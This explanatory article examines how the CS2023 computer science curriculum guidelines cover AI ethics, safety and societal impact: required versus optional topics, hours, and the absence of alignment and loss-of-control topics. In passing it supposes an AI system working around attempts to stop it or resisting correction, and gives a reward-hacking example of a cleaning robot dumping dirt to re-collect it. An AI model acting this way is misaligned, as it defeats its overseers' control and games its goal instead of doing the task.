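# AI ethics, safety and societal impact in the ACM, IEEE and AAAI computer science curriculum guidelines

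## How the guidelines mark a topic as required or optional

The computer science curriculum guidelines recommend what an undergraduate degree in computer science should teach. Professional societies publish a new edition about once a decade. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society (IEEE-CS) and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) wrote the current one, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), or CS2023. ACM and IEEE-CS had worked together on earlier editions, and AAAI joined them for this one. CS2023 separates the topics that every graduate must know from those that a department may leave out. How much a graduate learns about the ethics, societal impact and risks of AI depends heavily on whether those topics are required.

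ACM published the first edition, Curriculum 68, in 1968 and revised it in 1978. IEEE-CS joined for the 1991 edition. Computing Curricula 2001 was the first to cover computer science alone, and an interim revision followed in 2008. ACM and IEEE Computer Society's *Computer Science Curricula 2013* (2013), or CS2013, was the last full edition before the current one.

Volunteers write the guidelines. A steering committee of 17 led the work on CS2023, with Amruth Kumar of Ramapo College and Rajendra Raj of the Rochester Institute of Technology as co-chairs for ACM and IEEE-CS respectively. AAAI nominated two members, Eric Eaton and Susan Epstein. Each subject division had its own committee of experts, and the whole task force had 94 people from 17 countries.

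In CS2023, "required" means that the task force expects every department to teach the topic, but no university has to follow the guidelines. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society described their 2013 edition as guidance, "not as a minimal standard against which to evaluate a program", and thought it neither possible nor desirable to dictate curricula to such a wide range of institutions. The IEEE Computer Society made a stronger claim in its press release for CS2023, that curriculum guidelines "establish global requirements for the profession". This claim is publicity, since the societies cannot inspect or penalise a department. A department that needs outside approval gets it from an accreditation body, which has its own criteria.

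### Areas, units, topics and labels

CS2023 divides computer science into 17 knowledge areas, such as Artificial Intelligence (AI), Security (SEC) and Operating Systems (OS). The areas are made up of 162 knowledge units in total, and each unit lists related topics and their learning outcomes. For instance, the AI area has a unit called Search, whose topics include heuristic graph search, a family of methods that use estimates to find a good route through a network of possible steps.

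Every topic then gets one of three labels:

- **CS Core** topics are those that every computer science graduate must know.
- **KA Core** topics (KA stands for knowledge area) are recommendations for deeper study, in the areas that a department chooses to stress.
- **Non-core** topics are electives.

The same subject can appear under all three labels. For the standard search algorithm A*, knowing about it is CS Core, implementing it is KA Core, and its variants are Non-core.

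A department may cover the KA Core topics of some areas in great detail and those of others "minimally or not at all", according to ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI. KA Core is therefore the easiest label to misread, because "core" suggests an obligation. The three organizations suggest choosing areas that belong together and offer three sample combinations, for software, systems and applications. AI appears only in the applications combination, so a department that builds its degree around operating systems and networks can leave out all the deeper AI material and still fully follow the guidelines. The ethics area, Society, Ethics, and the Profession (SEP), is in all three combinations, as is mathematics.

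Alongside the labels stand estimates of classroom time. For each CS Core and KA Core topic the committees chose one of four skill levels:

- Explain: for example define, describe or summarise.
- Apply: compute, test or train.
- Evaluate: compare, criticise or recommend.
- Develop: design, construct or rewrite.

The levels loosely follow Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used ranking of learning tasks from remembering to creating. Teaching students to apply an idea can take longer than teaching them to explain it, so the estimated hours depend on the chosen level. The estimates for the CS Core total 270 hours. The task force assumes about 40 hours per course, so the CS Core is equivalent to a little under seven courses.

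In July and August 2023, 182 educators from 30 countries filled out surveys on whether every graduate must know each topic and at what skill level. The committees revised their lists of CS Core topics in response. Two rounds of formal review produced only two reviews of the AI draft and three of the SEP draft, compared with ten for introductory software development.

The task force describes much of the material that accompanies the topics as advice. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI call the learning outcomes "descriptive, not prescriptive", and renamed them "illustrative" learning outcomes. The skill levels are "recommended, not prescriptive". The sample courses, and the model curricula of 8, 10, 12 and 16 courses, are "suggestive, not prescriptive". Only the list of CS Core topics and the 270 hours are firm. For a topic such as bias in machine learning, the label determines whether students meet it,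 and the department decides how deeply to teach it. A lecturer can cover the topic with a definition and an example, or with a graded project.

SEP is both a knowledge area and the name of a unit in most of the other areas, where it lists the ethical and social questions specific to that subject. The task force says that it assigned core topics and hours only in the SEP area itself, so that teachers could decide how to spread the material across their courses. However, the AI area's own SEP unit, "Applications and Societal Impact" (AI-SEP), has three CS Core hours.

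### From two tiers to a single core

CS2013 split the core into two tiers. Every programme should teach all of Tier 1, which takes 165 hours, and at least 80% of Tier 2, which takes another 143. Older guidelines had made every core topic compulsory, but ACM and IEEE Computer Society had noticed that many strong departments left out at least an hour of the core. They thought it misleading to imply that these departments did not offer a real computer science degree.

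| | CS2013 | CS2023 |
|---|---|---|
| To teach in full | Tier 1: 165 hours | CS Core: 270 hours |
| To teach in large part | Tier 2: 143 hours, at least 80% | – |
| To choose from | Electives | KA Core and Non-core |
| Whole core | 308 hours | 270 hours |
| Smallest core within the rule | 279.4 hours | 270 hours |
| AI hours in the core | 10, all in Tier 2 | 12, all in CS Core |

The 2023 task force reduced the core because it had kept growing, from 280 hours in 2001 to 290 in 2008 and 308 in 2013. A large core is hard to fit into a compact degree or teach with few staff, and it leaves less time for specialisation. The task force kept the compulsory part to a minimum and let departments choose from the topics outside it. The new core is 38 hours shorter than the full 2013 core, but a department that already taught only the 2013 minimum saves just 9.4 hours. Software engineering fell from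 28 core hours to 6, while mathematics rose from 41 to 55 and both AI and SEP gained slightly.

Under the old rule in CS2013, a programme could omit up to 20 per cent of the 143 Tier 2 hours, or 28.6 hours. The AI area, then called Intelligent Systems, had 10 Tier 2 hours and no Tier 1 hours. A department could therefore apparently omit every core hour of AI and still comply.

The wording of the final CS2013 report probably still allowed a degree without any AI, although such a degree went against the report's spirit. The 80% minimum applies to Tier 2 topics, not hours, although ACM and IEEE Computer Society themselves converted it into hours to arrive at the 279.4 in the table. AI had 7% of the Tier 2 hours, so its topics could exceed the 20% allowance only if it had nearly three times as many topics per hour as the Tier 2 average, which seems unlikely. The report also says that a curriculum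 "should aim to cover 90-100%" of the Tier 2 topics and that all students should encounter the vast majority of them. But by the same conversion into hours, a department that covered 90% could still leave out about 14.3 hours, more than AI took up. The text also expressly allows students to concentrate on areas in which some Tier 2 topics are not required.

CS2023 closes that gap by requiring all 12 of its CS Core hours in AI. Another four hours, on basic search and probability, also serve AI but count under algorithms and mathematics. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a white paper from workshops organised by the National University of Singapore and Google, describes the change as a move from zero Tier 1 hours to "substantial required coverage". "Substantial" is a generous word for 12 hours, which is only two more than the core had before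 and less than a third of one course. The main change is that a department can no longer skip these hours and still claim to follow the guidelines.

### Three kinds of risk content

Topics about harm from AI fall into three groups, and they do not fare equally under these labels.

Social harms are harms from systems in use, such as bias, unfairness and loss of privacy. A typical case is a hiring tool that ranks applicants from one group lower because the employer did so in the past. Algorithmic bias is a CS Core topic in the AI area, so every graduate should have studied it.

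System safety covers the reliability, failure, security and liability of deployed systems, including who must pay when an autonomous robot injures a bystander. CS2023 lists liability in autonomous robotics as a Non-core topic, but gives general security its own CS Core hours.

Advanced-AI risk means misaligned goals, loss of human control and catastrophic misuse of highly capable AI. The standard example is a system that pursues an aim its developers did not intend and works around their attempts to stop it. The nearest CS Core entry in the AI area is a single line that groups human autonomy and oversight with regulation and legal requirements. A lecturer could use it to discuss loss of control, or could teach data protection law instead.

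### Changes since 2024

The task force knew that a ten-year cycle is slow for AI, and in the AI chapter it tells teachers to consider for themselves whether newer advances belong in their courses. When ACM announced CS2023 in June 2024, it described the guidelines as primarily an online resource, which ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI could update more often than a printed volume. They do not seem to have done so yet. They released a copy-edited version dated 28 April 2024, and they still date the web text January 2024.

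Discussion of a revision has begun. In February, at a computing education conference session titled *Computer Science Curricula CS2023 Revisited in Light of Generative AI*, designers of the guidelines debated what should change in the areas that generative AI has affected most (Kumar, Blumenthal and Jalote, 2026). The session did not change the text of CS2023, which Kumar, Blumenthal and Jalote say has been downloaded more than 300,000 times. In the same month, ACM (2026) published a task force report on generative AI in programming courses, with advice on oral and in-person assessment, code comprehension and AI literacy. The report is separate from CS2023 and does not change its core. ACM's committee for community colleges, the ACM CCECC, is updating its own guidance to follow CS2023.

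Degrees in AI itself are a separate matter. CS2023 covers only computer science, and its task force already listed AI among the disciplines that were splitting off. The three societies appear to have issued no joint guidelines for AI degrees, but other bodies have started to fill the space:

- CRA's *Designing AI Curriculum Pathways* (2026) offers recommendations for undergraduate AI programmes. The Computing Research Association (CRA) drew them from workshops in Atlanta and Phoenix with 29 participants from 29 institutions.
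- CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) contains draft accreditation criteria for bachelor's degrees with AI or machine learning in their titles. CSAB is the society that leads on computer science criteria within ABET, the US-based accreditor. It scheduled the vote for 6 November 2026, and approval would bring the criteria into effect in autumn 2027. The one outcome that the draft adds to the five general ones is technical: graduates should be able to design, implement and evaluate AI-based solutions to complex problems.

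*Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026), a survey of American AI degrees in early 2026, found that they varied greatly in size and requirements. Every major required a course in general AI or machine learning. More than a third of majors and just under a quarter of minors required a course in AI ethics.

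## The Society, Ethics, and the Profession area and its growth since 2013

Most of what CS2023 requires on ethics and society is in the SEP area. Its 11 units have 18 CS Core hours, a little under half a course, and 14 KA Core hours. In CS2013 the area was called Social Issues and Professional Practice and had 11 hours in Tier 1 and five in Tier 2.

| Unit | Tier 1 (2013) | Tier 2 (2013) | CS Core (2023) | KA Core (2023) |
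|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Methods for Ethical Analysis | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Professional Ethics | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Intellectual Property | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Communication | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sustainability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| History | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Economies of Computing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Security Policies, Laws and Computer Crimes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
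| Diversity, Equity, Inclusion and Accessibility | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 18 | 14 |

ACM says that the area's hours have doubled since 2013, from 16 to 32. The new total includes 14 KA Core hours, which no department has to teach. The hours that every department must teach rose from 11 to 18. The 2013 figure excludes the area's five Tier 2 hours because departments could leave out a fifth of all Tier 2 hours, which was enough to skip these five.

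Whether the area's share of the core grew depends on the baseline. Its 11 hours in 2013 were 6.7% of Tier 1, and its 18 hours now are also 6.7% of the CS Core. Measured against the whole 2013 core, its share rose from 5.2% (16 of 308 hours) to 6.7%. The second comparison is better for a department that taught nearly all of Tier 2, as the 2013 report advised. Such a department gains only about two hours of required material on ethics and society.

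Compared with Tier 1, the net gain is seven hours. The new unit on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility has two hours, as does the unit on security policies and computer crime, which was previously all elective. Social Context gained two hours, and Communication and History gained one each, while Intellectual Property lost one. Professional Ethics, which contains the material on accountability, still has two.

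Economies of Computing is the only unit without CS Core time. It contains the topic on automation, AI and their effects on job markets, so a student can graduate without studying how AI affects employment. One sample learning outcome in the History unit mentions fears that AI will replace workers, but sample outcomes are not binding.

### AI and accountability in the core topics

In ACM's *SEP*, the web version of the 2013 area, no core topic mentions AI. In CS2023, five CS Core topics do. Social Context has three of them:

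- the social implications of a world in which the capabilities of AI and social media are changing quickly;
- the impact of applications such as AI on people's well-being and on their physical, emotional and economic safety;
- the consequences of using AI, biometrics and algorithmic decision-making in civic life, for example in policing or in distributing resources.

The Privacy unit adds the effects of widespread data collection, including for AI, and the Sustainability unit adds the environmental impact of training and using AI models. Sustainability also includes algorithmic bias, as an example of the social impact of implementation decisions, but a lecturer who expects the unit to cover only energy and waste could easily miss it.

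The topic on civic life ends with "how human agency and oversight is crucial", a phrase the task force seems to have added late. ACM's *SEP* (2022), an early draft, had a topic on biometrics and decision-making algorithms in civic life but did not mention AI there. ACM's *SEP CS Core*, an undated and apparently later draft, mentions AI but not oversight. The final wording most naturally describes cases such as a police officer checking a facial recognition match before an arrest. A lecturer could extend it to highly capable systems that resist correction, but none of the 11 units has a topic on misaligned goals or loss of control. The closest topic to catastrophic misuse is a CS Core topic on attacks on critical infrastructure, such as electrical grids and pipelines, which does not mention AI.

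Several other AI topics are only KA Core, including the European Union's AI Act, the systemic effects of generative AI, and systems that use other people's data (the example given is large language models). A department can therefore leave out the dispute over training models on copyrighted work, even though intellectual property is a required subject.

Accountability, responsibility and liability form a single CS Core topic in Professional Ethics. In 2013 the topic was in Tier 1, with software correctness, reliability and safety among its examples. ACM has since added warranty, negligence and strict liability, under which a producer can owe damages without having been careless. The topic now also includes considering whether a product should be built at all, "not just doing so because it is technically possible". That question applies to AI as much as to any other product, and it was not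 in either draft.

Another new CS Core topic, which every graduate should learn, covers strategies for recognising and reporting systems or conduct that may break the law or a professional code. Ethical dissent, whistleblowing, and the conflict between a quick launch and professional standards of quality are in the KA Core, so departments need not teach them. All three were in Tier 2 in 2013.

### What became of the unit on safety-critical systems

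Earlier guidelines had a required unit on software that can injure people. *Social, Ethical, and Professional Issues* (2000), a working draft of the 2001 guidelines, gave two of the area's 16 core hours to "Risks and liabilities of safety-critical systems". The unit covered risk assessment and management, the implications of software complexity, and historical cases such as the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software contributed to massive overdoses in the 1980s.

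The unit remained for most of the decade. *Social and Professional Issues*, which is probably the 2008 interim revision, still gave it two core hours, under the shorter title "Risks". By then it had five learning objectives. Students had to explain why testing cannot guarantee correctness, and how correctness, reliability and safety differ. (A program can meet its specification and still be unsafe if the specification omits a hazard.) They also had to discuss the hidden problems of reusing existing components, compare approaches to managing risk, and outline the role of risk management in system design.

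CS2013 has no such unit. It moved liability and safety into the accountability topic in Professional Ethics and made risk management an elective topic in the communication unit. That topic covers the competing risks of a software project, such as technology, people, market and finance. Most of these are risks to the project and its budget rather than to patients or passengers. CS2013 also dropped the accident cases from the core topics. The closest remaining example is a suggestion in the introduction that students might write a program to control a laser during eye surgery.

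CS2023 drops the elective on project risk from the communication unit and the mention of a laser from the introduction. Risk assessment now appears in the Security area, where ACM lists it as part of the "security mindset" that every graduate should develop. Security also has one CS Core hour on engineering, which includes building systems that stay dependable despite errors, accidents or attackers, and deciding how much risk to accept. Systems Fundamentals has two CS Core hours on reliability.

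The impact of AI on security and privacy, both as a defence and as a tool for attackers, is a CS Core topic in the Security knowledge area. The more specific material on whether an AI system deserves trust, such as verified training data, repeatable tests and independent validation, is KA Core.

The core therefore still covers the engineering side of the old unit. It leaves much less time for the other half, in which students examined how a particular system came to hurt people and who was responsible. If a lecturer divided the two hours of Professional Ethics evenly among its seven CS Core topics, accountability would get about 17 minutes. A teacher could cover the Therac-25 in the History unit, which stresses learning from past failures and the harm they did, but the guidelines don't require it.

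### How the hours reach other courses

Departments may spread the 18 hours across technical subjects instead of teaching them as a separate course. The SEP units in other areas show where the material could fit, but they usually add no hours. For Systems Fundamentals, for example, the table of hours has only the note "Included in SEP hours".

AI-SEP, with three CS Core hours, and the SEP unit in Security, with one CS Core hour and two KA Core hours, are exceptions. The Security unit covers privacy, the social impact of security failures, the relevant laws and the ethics of designing secure systems, and it also draws on four hours from the SEP area. With these additions, at least 22 of the 270 CS Core hours, or 8%, go to ethics and society.

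Software engineering, networking, mathematics and parallel computing have no SEP unit. The first two omissions are odd, since ACM names software engineering and computer networks among the courses that provide an "obvious context" for analysing ethical issues.

A sample course called Fundamentals of Computer Security illustrates the risk of spreading SEP hours across courses. It combines material from many areas, including nine hours from SEP and from the SEP units of Security, AI and human-computer interaction. The suggested hours total 66, far more than the usual 40. ACM accepts that the list is too long and lets instructors decide what to drop. They could drop technical or ethical topics, and nobody will notice missing ethics material unless someone keeps track of it across the whole degree.

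### Integrated or separate teaching

For two decades the guidelines gave roughly the same advice, which was to require one ethics course and include short modules in technical courses. The 2013 text said that four units, including Professional Ethics and Intellectual Property, did not fit easily into other courses and were hard to cover without a dedicated course. But it warned that a separate course alone would reinforce "the false notion that technical processes are void of these other relevant issues". The 2022 draft still suggested that the best approach was perhaps one required course plus ethics material in other courses.

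The final version moves clearly towards teaching these topics within technical courses. ACM says that people too often assume the topics do not suit such courses, when many arise there naturally or take little effort to include. It still sees value in dedicated courses that complement this teaching, but says that relying on a separate course alone "should be a last resort". The task force accepts that some departments will have to do so, for instance because they do not offer the technical courses where the topics would fit.

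The task force wants SEP topics taught from the first year onwards, mainly because students may be misled by where ethics appears in the timetable. If ethics appears only in its own course, they may conclude that technical decisions have nothing to do with it. If it appears only in the final year, they may think it matters only for advanced work.

*Social and Professional Issues* describes what was then an "unresolved pedagogical conflict" over whether to place the required course early or late. An early course teaches methods of analysis before students need them, and reaches students who leave for a job before finishing. Students in a late course know enough to judge the technical alternatives, which helps them weigh the ethical implications. Integrating the subject from the first year avoids this choice, provided that later courses return to it.

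Even the task force considers one unit, Methods for Ethical Analysis, hard to integrate into other courses. It teaches students to find the premises of an argument, avoid fallacies and apply ethical theories, and all the other SEP units depend on it. The task force points out that nobody expects students to write a proof by induction before they take discrete mathematics, yet departments often expect ethical analysis from students who have never studied moral philosophy. Without that training, graduates tend to fall back on whatever feels right to them. This is a strong argument for some separate teaching, and the task force suggests a first-year course, a seminar or online independent study.

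It also raises the problem of who should teach. The task force says that most computing lecturers are not moral philosophers. It recommends an interdisciplinary team for separate courses and suggests that technical lecturers might bring in experts in law or ethics. Both options require money and coordination, and CS2023 does not estimate how much.

Critics of integration worry that nobody will own the material. Higher Education Whisperer's *Social Issues and Professional Practice in Computer Science Degrees* (2013), a blog post about the previous guidelines, observed that programme designers tend to put technical content first and hope that social and professional issues get covered "somewhere, somehow". The post recommended teaching these issues early in the degree to save time and resources overall. CS2023 does not remove the risk that they will be left out. Students and outside reviewers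 can see from the timetable that a separate course is missing, but they probably cannot see that a department has left out nine hours scattered over six courses.

A department can assign the material explicitly. UC Riverside did so when it made ethical and social issues a stated objective of four required courses: compilers, operating systems, computer architecture and a final project. It rewrote each syllabus to specify which issues the course would cover, and prepared an instructor's manual with a classification of topics. The staff believed that students learn ethics best alongside their regular work. This arrangement makes someone responsible for every topic, at least formally. But all four courses are in the third and fourth years, and the CS2023 task force advises against placing the material that late.

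CS2023 also includes two sample courses for departments that prefer a dedicated course. The fuller one has 32 hours and covers every unit, and the minimal one has 18 hours and covers only the CS Core. ACM presents both as complements to the teaching in technical courses, not as replacements. The minimal course is the safer choice for a department where few lecturers are willing to teach ethics, because it would at least guarantee that all the required hours are scheduled and have a teacher.

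The task force's preference for integration is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning and teaching experience than on measured results. None of the 13 references in the SEP chapter is a study of how well students learn ethics under either arrangement. The recommended materials include Harvard's and Stanford's programmes for embedding ethics in technical courses, collections of syllabi, and a method of teaching ethics through science fiction. They show that integrated teaching is feasible, at least at two wealthy universities.

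## Societal impact and risk in the artificial intelligence area

AI-SEP, the AI area's unit on ethics and society, has three CS Core hours, a quarter of the area's CS Core hours and 1.1% of the CS Core overall. It also has three KA Core hours. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the AI chapter of CS2023, Eaton, Dodds, Epstein and colleagues (2024) devote the required CS Core hours to an application of AI, generative models, and an overview of AI's effects on society.

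### The required topics

Each class studies at least one application in a field such as medicine, education or social media. Students turn a practical problem into one that an AI system can solve, learn what to do if the problem is underspecified, and check and clean the data. They also look for bias in the data, the algorithm and the evaluation, and assess how the application would affect society.

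A program that detects skin cancer in photographs could be biased in three ways. If most of the training photographs show pale skin, the data set is biased. If the developers tune the program for overall accuracy, it may do badly on patients with darker skin because there are few of them in the data, which is algorithmic bias. If the test photographs come from the same clinics as the training photographs, the results will not show the problem, which is evaluation bias.

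The choice of application strongly affects what students learn. A class that studies hiring software will probably spend its time on discrimination, while one that studies crop forecasts may hardly mention it. One reviewer wanted a list of the major ethical issues in each field, but the AI committee declined because it wanted to leave lecturers as much flexibility as possible, according to ACM's *Version Beta Revision Report*.

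Students also get a high-level overview of image generators and large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), including their uses and "shortcomings/pitfalls". Eaton and colleagues do not list the pitfalls, but in a separate chapter on generative AI, ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI name two that teachers must discuss: hallucinations, in which a model generates false information, and biases from the training data.

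The overview of societal impact has six headings: ethics; fairness; trust and explainability; privacy and the use of training data; human autonomy and oversight, with regulations and legal requirements; and sustainability. A lecturer who spends one of the three hours on this overview has about ten minutes per heading.

The machine learning unit includes some ethics in its four CS Core hours. Students examine bias again, along with "unintended consequences", using real data and case studies. They should also learn what a model is doing, where it falls short and what its decisions imply. More detailed work on privacy, fairness, intellectual property and explainability in machine learning is KA Core. A graduate will therefore have heard of privacy and fairness in the AI-SEP overview, but may not have dealt with them while training a model.

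ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI recommend the skill levels Explain and Evaluate for AI-SEP and for the ethics of machine learning, so students should be able to describe a problem such as bias and evaluate a system for it. For the main search algorithms, they recommend Develop and Apply. A graduate may have written a search program from scratch without ever having reduced a model's bias or tested a model for unsafe behaviour. The KA Core hours of AI-SEP add another application and more discussion, but still at the Explain and Evaluate levels.

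### How the unit grew

The ten core hours for AI in CS2013 covered fundamental issues, search, knowledge representation and machine learning, with none for societal impact. Eaton and Epstein, in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* (2024), count societal impact among the topics the 2013 recommendations omitted. Ethics was apparently at most an elective topic in the AI area.

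The first draft of the new edition, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Area* (2022), allotted one CS Core hour and two KA Core hours to AI-SEP. It listed only ethics, fairness, and trust and explainability as societal issues, and placed the ethics of machine learning only in the KA Core. ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (August 2023) allotted the unit two hours at each level. The committee had added generative models, privacy, human autonomy and oversight, and sustainability, and moved bias in machine learning into the CS Core.

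In that draft, human autonomy and oversight had their own heading. The committee later added regulations and legal requirements to it, which made the topic easier to teach without discussing control.

Reviewers of the beta version repeatedly asked for more coverage of ethics. One wanted a separate unit on AI ethics and societal impact, and another suggested cutting search to make room for ethics. A third proposed a new structure with two units of time for ethical implications, two for applications and societal impact, and two for human-centred AI. The committee rejected all three proposals, answering that search needed the hours it had been given and that ethics belonged with applications, in AI-SEP.

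AAAI members had more success in October 2023. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* contains a comment that the draft was very good but needed "a bit more emphasis on the ethical issues". The committee agreed and raised AI-SEP from two hours to three at both levels. However, it used the same extra hour to meet a request for more material on how generative models work, so ethics did not gain the full hour.

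Other comments led to smaller changes. A member pointed out that none of the 16 learning outcomes in machine learning mentioned ethics, so the committee added one that did. It also added ethical issues to the units on agents and robotics after a complaint that the draft ignored "HUGE ethical issues around robotics". Both units are entirely Non-core, so the additions to them did not change what a typical graduate learns.

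Neither revision report includes a request to cover misaligned goals, loss of control or catastrophic misuse. The reports list only the main comments, so someone may have raised these topics elsewhere. Still, it seems more likely that nobody pressed for them than that the committee weighed them against other topics and rejected them.

### Time in the model courses

Eaton and colleagues suggest how to combine the units into courses. AI-SEP takes four of the 38 hours in their general AI course (10.5%), four of 44 in their machine learning course (9.1%), and three of 42 in their robotics course (7.1%). They want robotics lecturers to use those three hours mainly for societal impact because robotics is already an application.

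AI-SEP has six core hours, three CS Core and three KA Core. A department that relied on the general AI course to cover them would be two hours short. Machine learning gets 12 hours in that course, two more than its full core. The department could cover the two missing AI-SEP hours elsewhere, such as in a final-year project, but it would have to plan for this.

All these courses are supposed to teach AI-SEP alongside the technical material. A class might apply decision trees to land use, for example, and then assess the social and environmental effects. Eaton and Epstein argue that an application makes the discussion concrete and lets students see how technical choices affect the ethical issues. Using a language model to write video game dialogue raises different questions from using the same model to summarise legal texts for a trial defence.

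This approach works well for social harms, because unfairness usually has identifiable victims in a particular setting, but less well for risks that come from a system's general abilities. For example, a class can study a hiring tool thoroughly without ever asking what would happen if an AI system worked around attempts to stop it.

### Risk topics by label

Several other areas include topics on the risks of AI or of software in general. The table groups the main topics outside the SEP area.

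| | CS Core | KA Core | Non-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social harms | Bias in data, algorithms and evaluation; overview of fairness, privacy and sustainability; harm and disparate impact of designs | Privacy, fairness and explainability in machine learning; deepfakes | Bias in robots' decisions; accountability for AI-generated outputs |
| System safety | Pitfalls of generative models; effect of AI on security; goals of testing, including reliability and security | Trust in AI systems; risk identification; testing of safety-critical software; safety of robots and embedded systems | Liability in autonomous robotics; public safety around robots; formal methods |
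| Advanced-AI risk | Nearest topic: human autonomy and oversight | The same topic in more depth | Autonomous weapons; human oversight and control of robots |

Among topics in AI ethics and safety, social harms are the most firmly established in the guidelines. They are covered in the AI area and also in the human-computer interaction area, which has two CS Core hours on accountability in design, including harm, disparate impact and the role of AI.

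Coverage of system safety is more uneven. The effect of AI on security is a required topic, but trust in AI systems is not. The topic on trust includes "ethical operating boundaries" and "unintended consequences from: adverse effect". The second phrase looks like an editing error, and lecturers have to guess what it covers. Another KA Core topic in Security lists biased algorithms and training data alongside copyright violation as risks of building and operating AI systems.

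The Software Engineering area has a similar division. All students learn why testing matters and how to check both that they built a product correctly and that they built the right one. Identifying and managing a product's risks, including ethical ones, is KA Core, as are the special difficulties of testing safety-critical software, whose failure can kill someone. Formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check what a program does, are Non-core. A graduate could therefore know how to test an ordinary program without learning how testing differs for safety-critical software.

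The robotics unit comes closest to covering advanced-AI risk, with explicit topics on autonomous weapons and on "human oversight and control". These topics are Non-core and concern robots, so a student who works only with language models or software agents has no particular reason to take the unit. The unit on agents, also Non-core, covers the ethics and regulation of AI systems that interact with people, but not how to keep such systems under control.

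### What is absent

The chapters on AI, Security, SEP, Systems Fundamentals, Specialized Platform Development and generative AI contain no topic on any of the following, and neither do the Software Engineering units on requirements, testing and reliability:

- alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend;
- loss of control;
- catastrophic or existential risk from AI;
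- catastrophic misuse of AI, such as help with making biological weapons.

The guidelines use the word "misuse" for such things as facial recognition and improper access to computers. The generative AI chapter mentions deepfakes, misinformation, more dangerous malware and attacks on AI models, all of which were already familiar harms in 2023. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI nevertheless describe the chapter as speculative and say it was too early to predict the effects of generative AI on computer science education.

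The required topics include most of the ideas a lecturer would need to explain alignment. Students learn about agents that pursue goals or maximise a utility function (a numerical score for how good an outcome is), about degrees of autonomy, and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They also discuss underspecified problems and unintended consequences. The CS Core does not require lecturers to connect these ideas, but they could do so with a simple example. If developers reward a cleaning robot for every gram of dirt it collects, it may learn to empty its bin on the floor and start again.

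The guidelines also include some more advanced techniques as options, such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's aims from their behaviour and is a Non-core topic in machine learning. In Security, a sample learning outcome for the KA Core is to "evaluate and predict emergent behavior" in AI and other fields. This is very ambitious for an undergraduate, and the unit has no topic on emergent behaviour.

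### Whether to require advanced-AI risk

Eaton and Epstein do not discuss advanced-AI risk in their account of the curriculum, but their general reasons for limiting the core would support leaving the topic out of it. They note that CS2023 has to work for community colleges and small liberal arts colleges as well as research universities, and admit that the result is "one-size-fits-none".

The committee wanted the AI material to last ten years. In the 18 months between the first draft and the final version, generative models came into wide use and the committee had to add them. It therefore concentrated on essential techniques and ideas and let lecturers choose current applications. Material on the risks of particular models could also go out of date quickly.

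Another difficulty was that even the volunteers who wrote the curriculum disagreed about what belonged in the core, and outside comments widened the disagreement. Some AAAI members thought that the draft neglected classical AI, while others found it archaic and wanted more deep learning. The risks of advanced AI would probably have caused at least as much argument, since researchers disagree about how likely loss of control is and how to prevent it. Finding someone to teach the topic could also be hard, because a small department may have nobody who works on AI, let alone on its safety.

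The task force's own principles can support a requirement. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI want every graduate to take responsibility for the "whole solution", including its effects on society. They also quote the 1991 guidelines, which expected future practitioners to anticipate a product's impact before introducing it. Eaton and Epstein expect that many computer science students will have to apply machine learning models in their work. Graduates who did not specialise in AI are the least likely to have taken the optional topics, but they may still have to decide how much freedom to give an AI system.

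A lecturer could introduce misaligned goals with one example in a class on agents, in perhaps ten minutes, so the need for a small core is a weak reason to leave out the subject entirely. Rapid change is also a weak reason, because the basic idea that a system can pursue the wrong goal does not depend on any particular model. Disagreement did not keep the Turing test "and its flaws" out of the CS Core. Lack of expertise is a more serious problem. A lecturer who does not know the subject could easily exaggerate or dismiss the danger, so a requirement would work much better with good teaching materials.

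Lecturers can already add advanced-AI risk to their courses, because the AI chapter advises them to keep course content current. Eaton and colleagues illustrate this advice with new techniques, such as large language models, and do not mention newly recognised risks. A lecturer could reasonably apply the advice to both, but a department that teaches nothing on advanced-AI risk still follows the guidelines. Some American AI degrees require a course in AI ethics, but even that course may cover only bias and privacy.

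## What ABET accreditation and the ACM Code of Ethics demand

CS2023 is voluntary, but a department that wants accreditation must meet its accreditor's criteria. In the United States that accreditor is usually ABET. ABET's criteria require every computing graduate to be able to make ethical judgments, but the criteria for computer science do not mention AI. ACM's code of ethics deals directly with the risks of machine learning, but it binds only ACM members.

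### How accreditation binds a department

ABET accreditation is voluntary. The *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual* requires a programme that seeks it to prove that it complies with all of ABET's policies, procedures and criteria. The department writes a self-study, which reviewers check against the criteria. ABET carries out this comprehensive review every six years (ABET, 2026). If the reviewers find problems, the department must submit a report or receive another visit before the next comprehensive review.

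ABET has two sets of criteria. General criteria apply to every computing degree, and program criteria apply to degrees with particular words in their titles. A degree called "computer science" must meet both the general criteria and the computer science criteria.

According to ABET's *Accreditation Statistics* (2026), 438 of the 673 bachelor's degrees in computing that had ABET accreditation on 1 October 2025 were in computer science. Some of the best-known departments, including those at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, offer computer science degrees without it. Students and employers probably care more about these departments' reputations than they would about accreditation.

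ABET rarely refuses accreditation to computing programmes. In the 2025 figures, 111 of the 129 general reviews of these programmes (86%) ended with accreditation until the next general review, most of the others led only to an interim report, and none ended in refusal. In the previous five years, ABET refused accreditation to computing programmes only in 2022, and then in less than 1% of reviews. These figures do not prove that the standards are low, because departments that expect to fail may not apply. Still, a department seems unlikely to lose its accreditation only because it taught little ethics.

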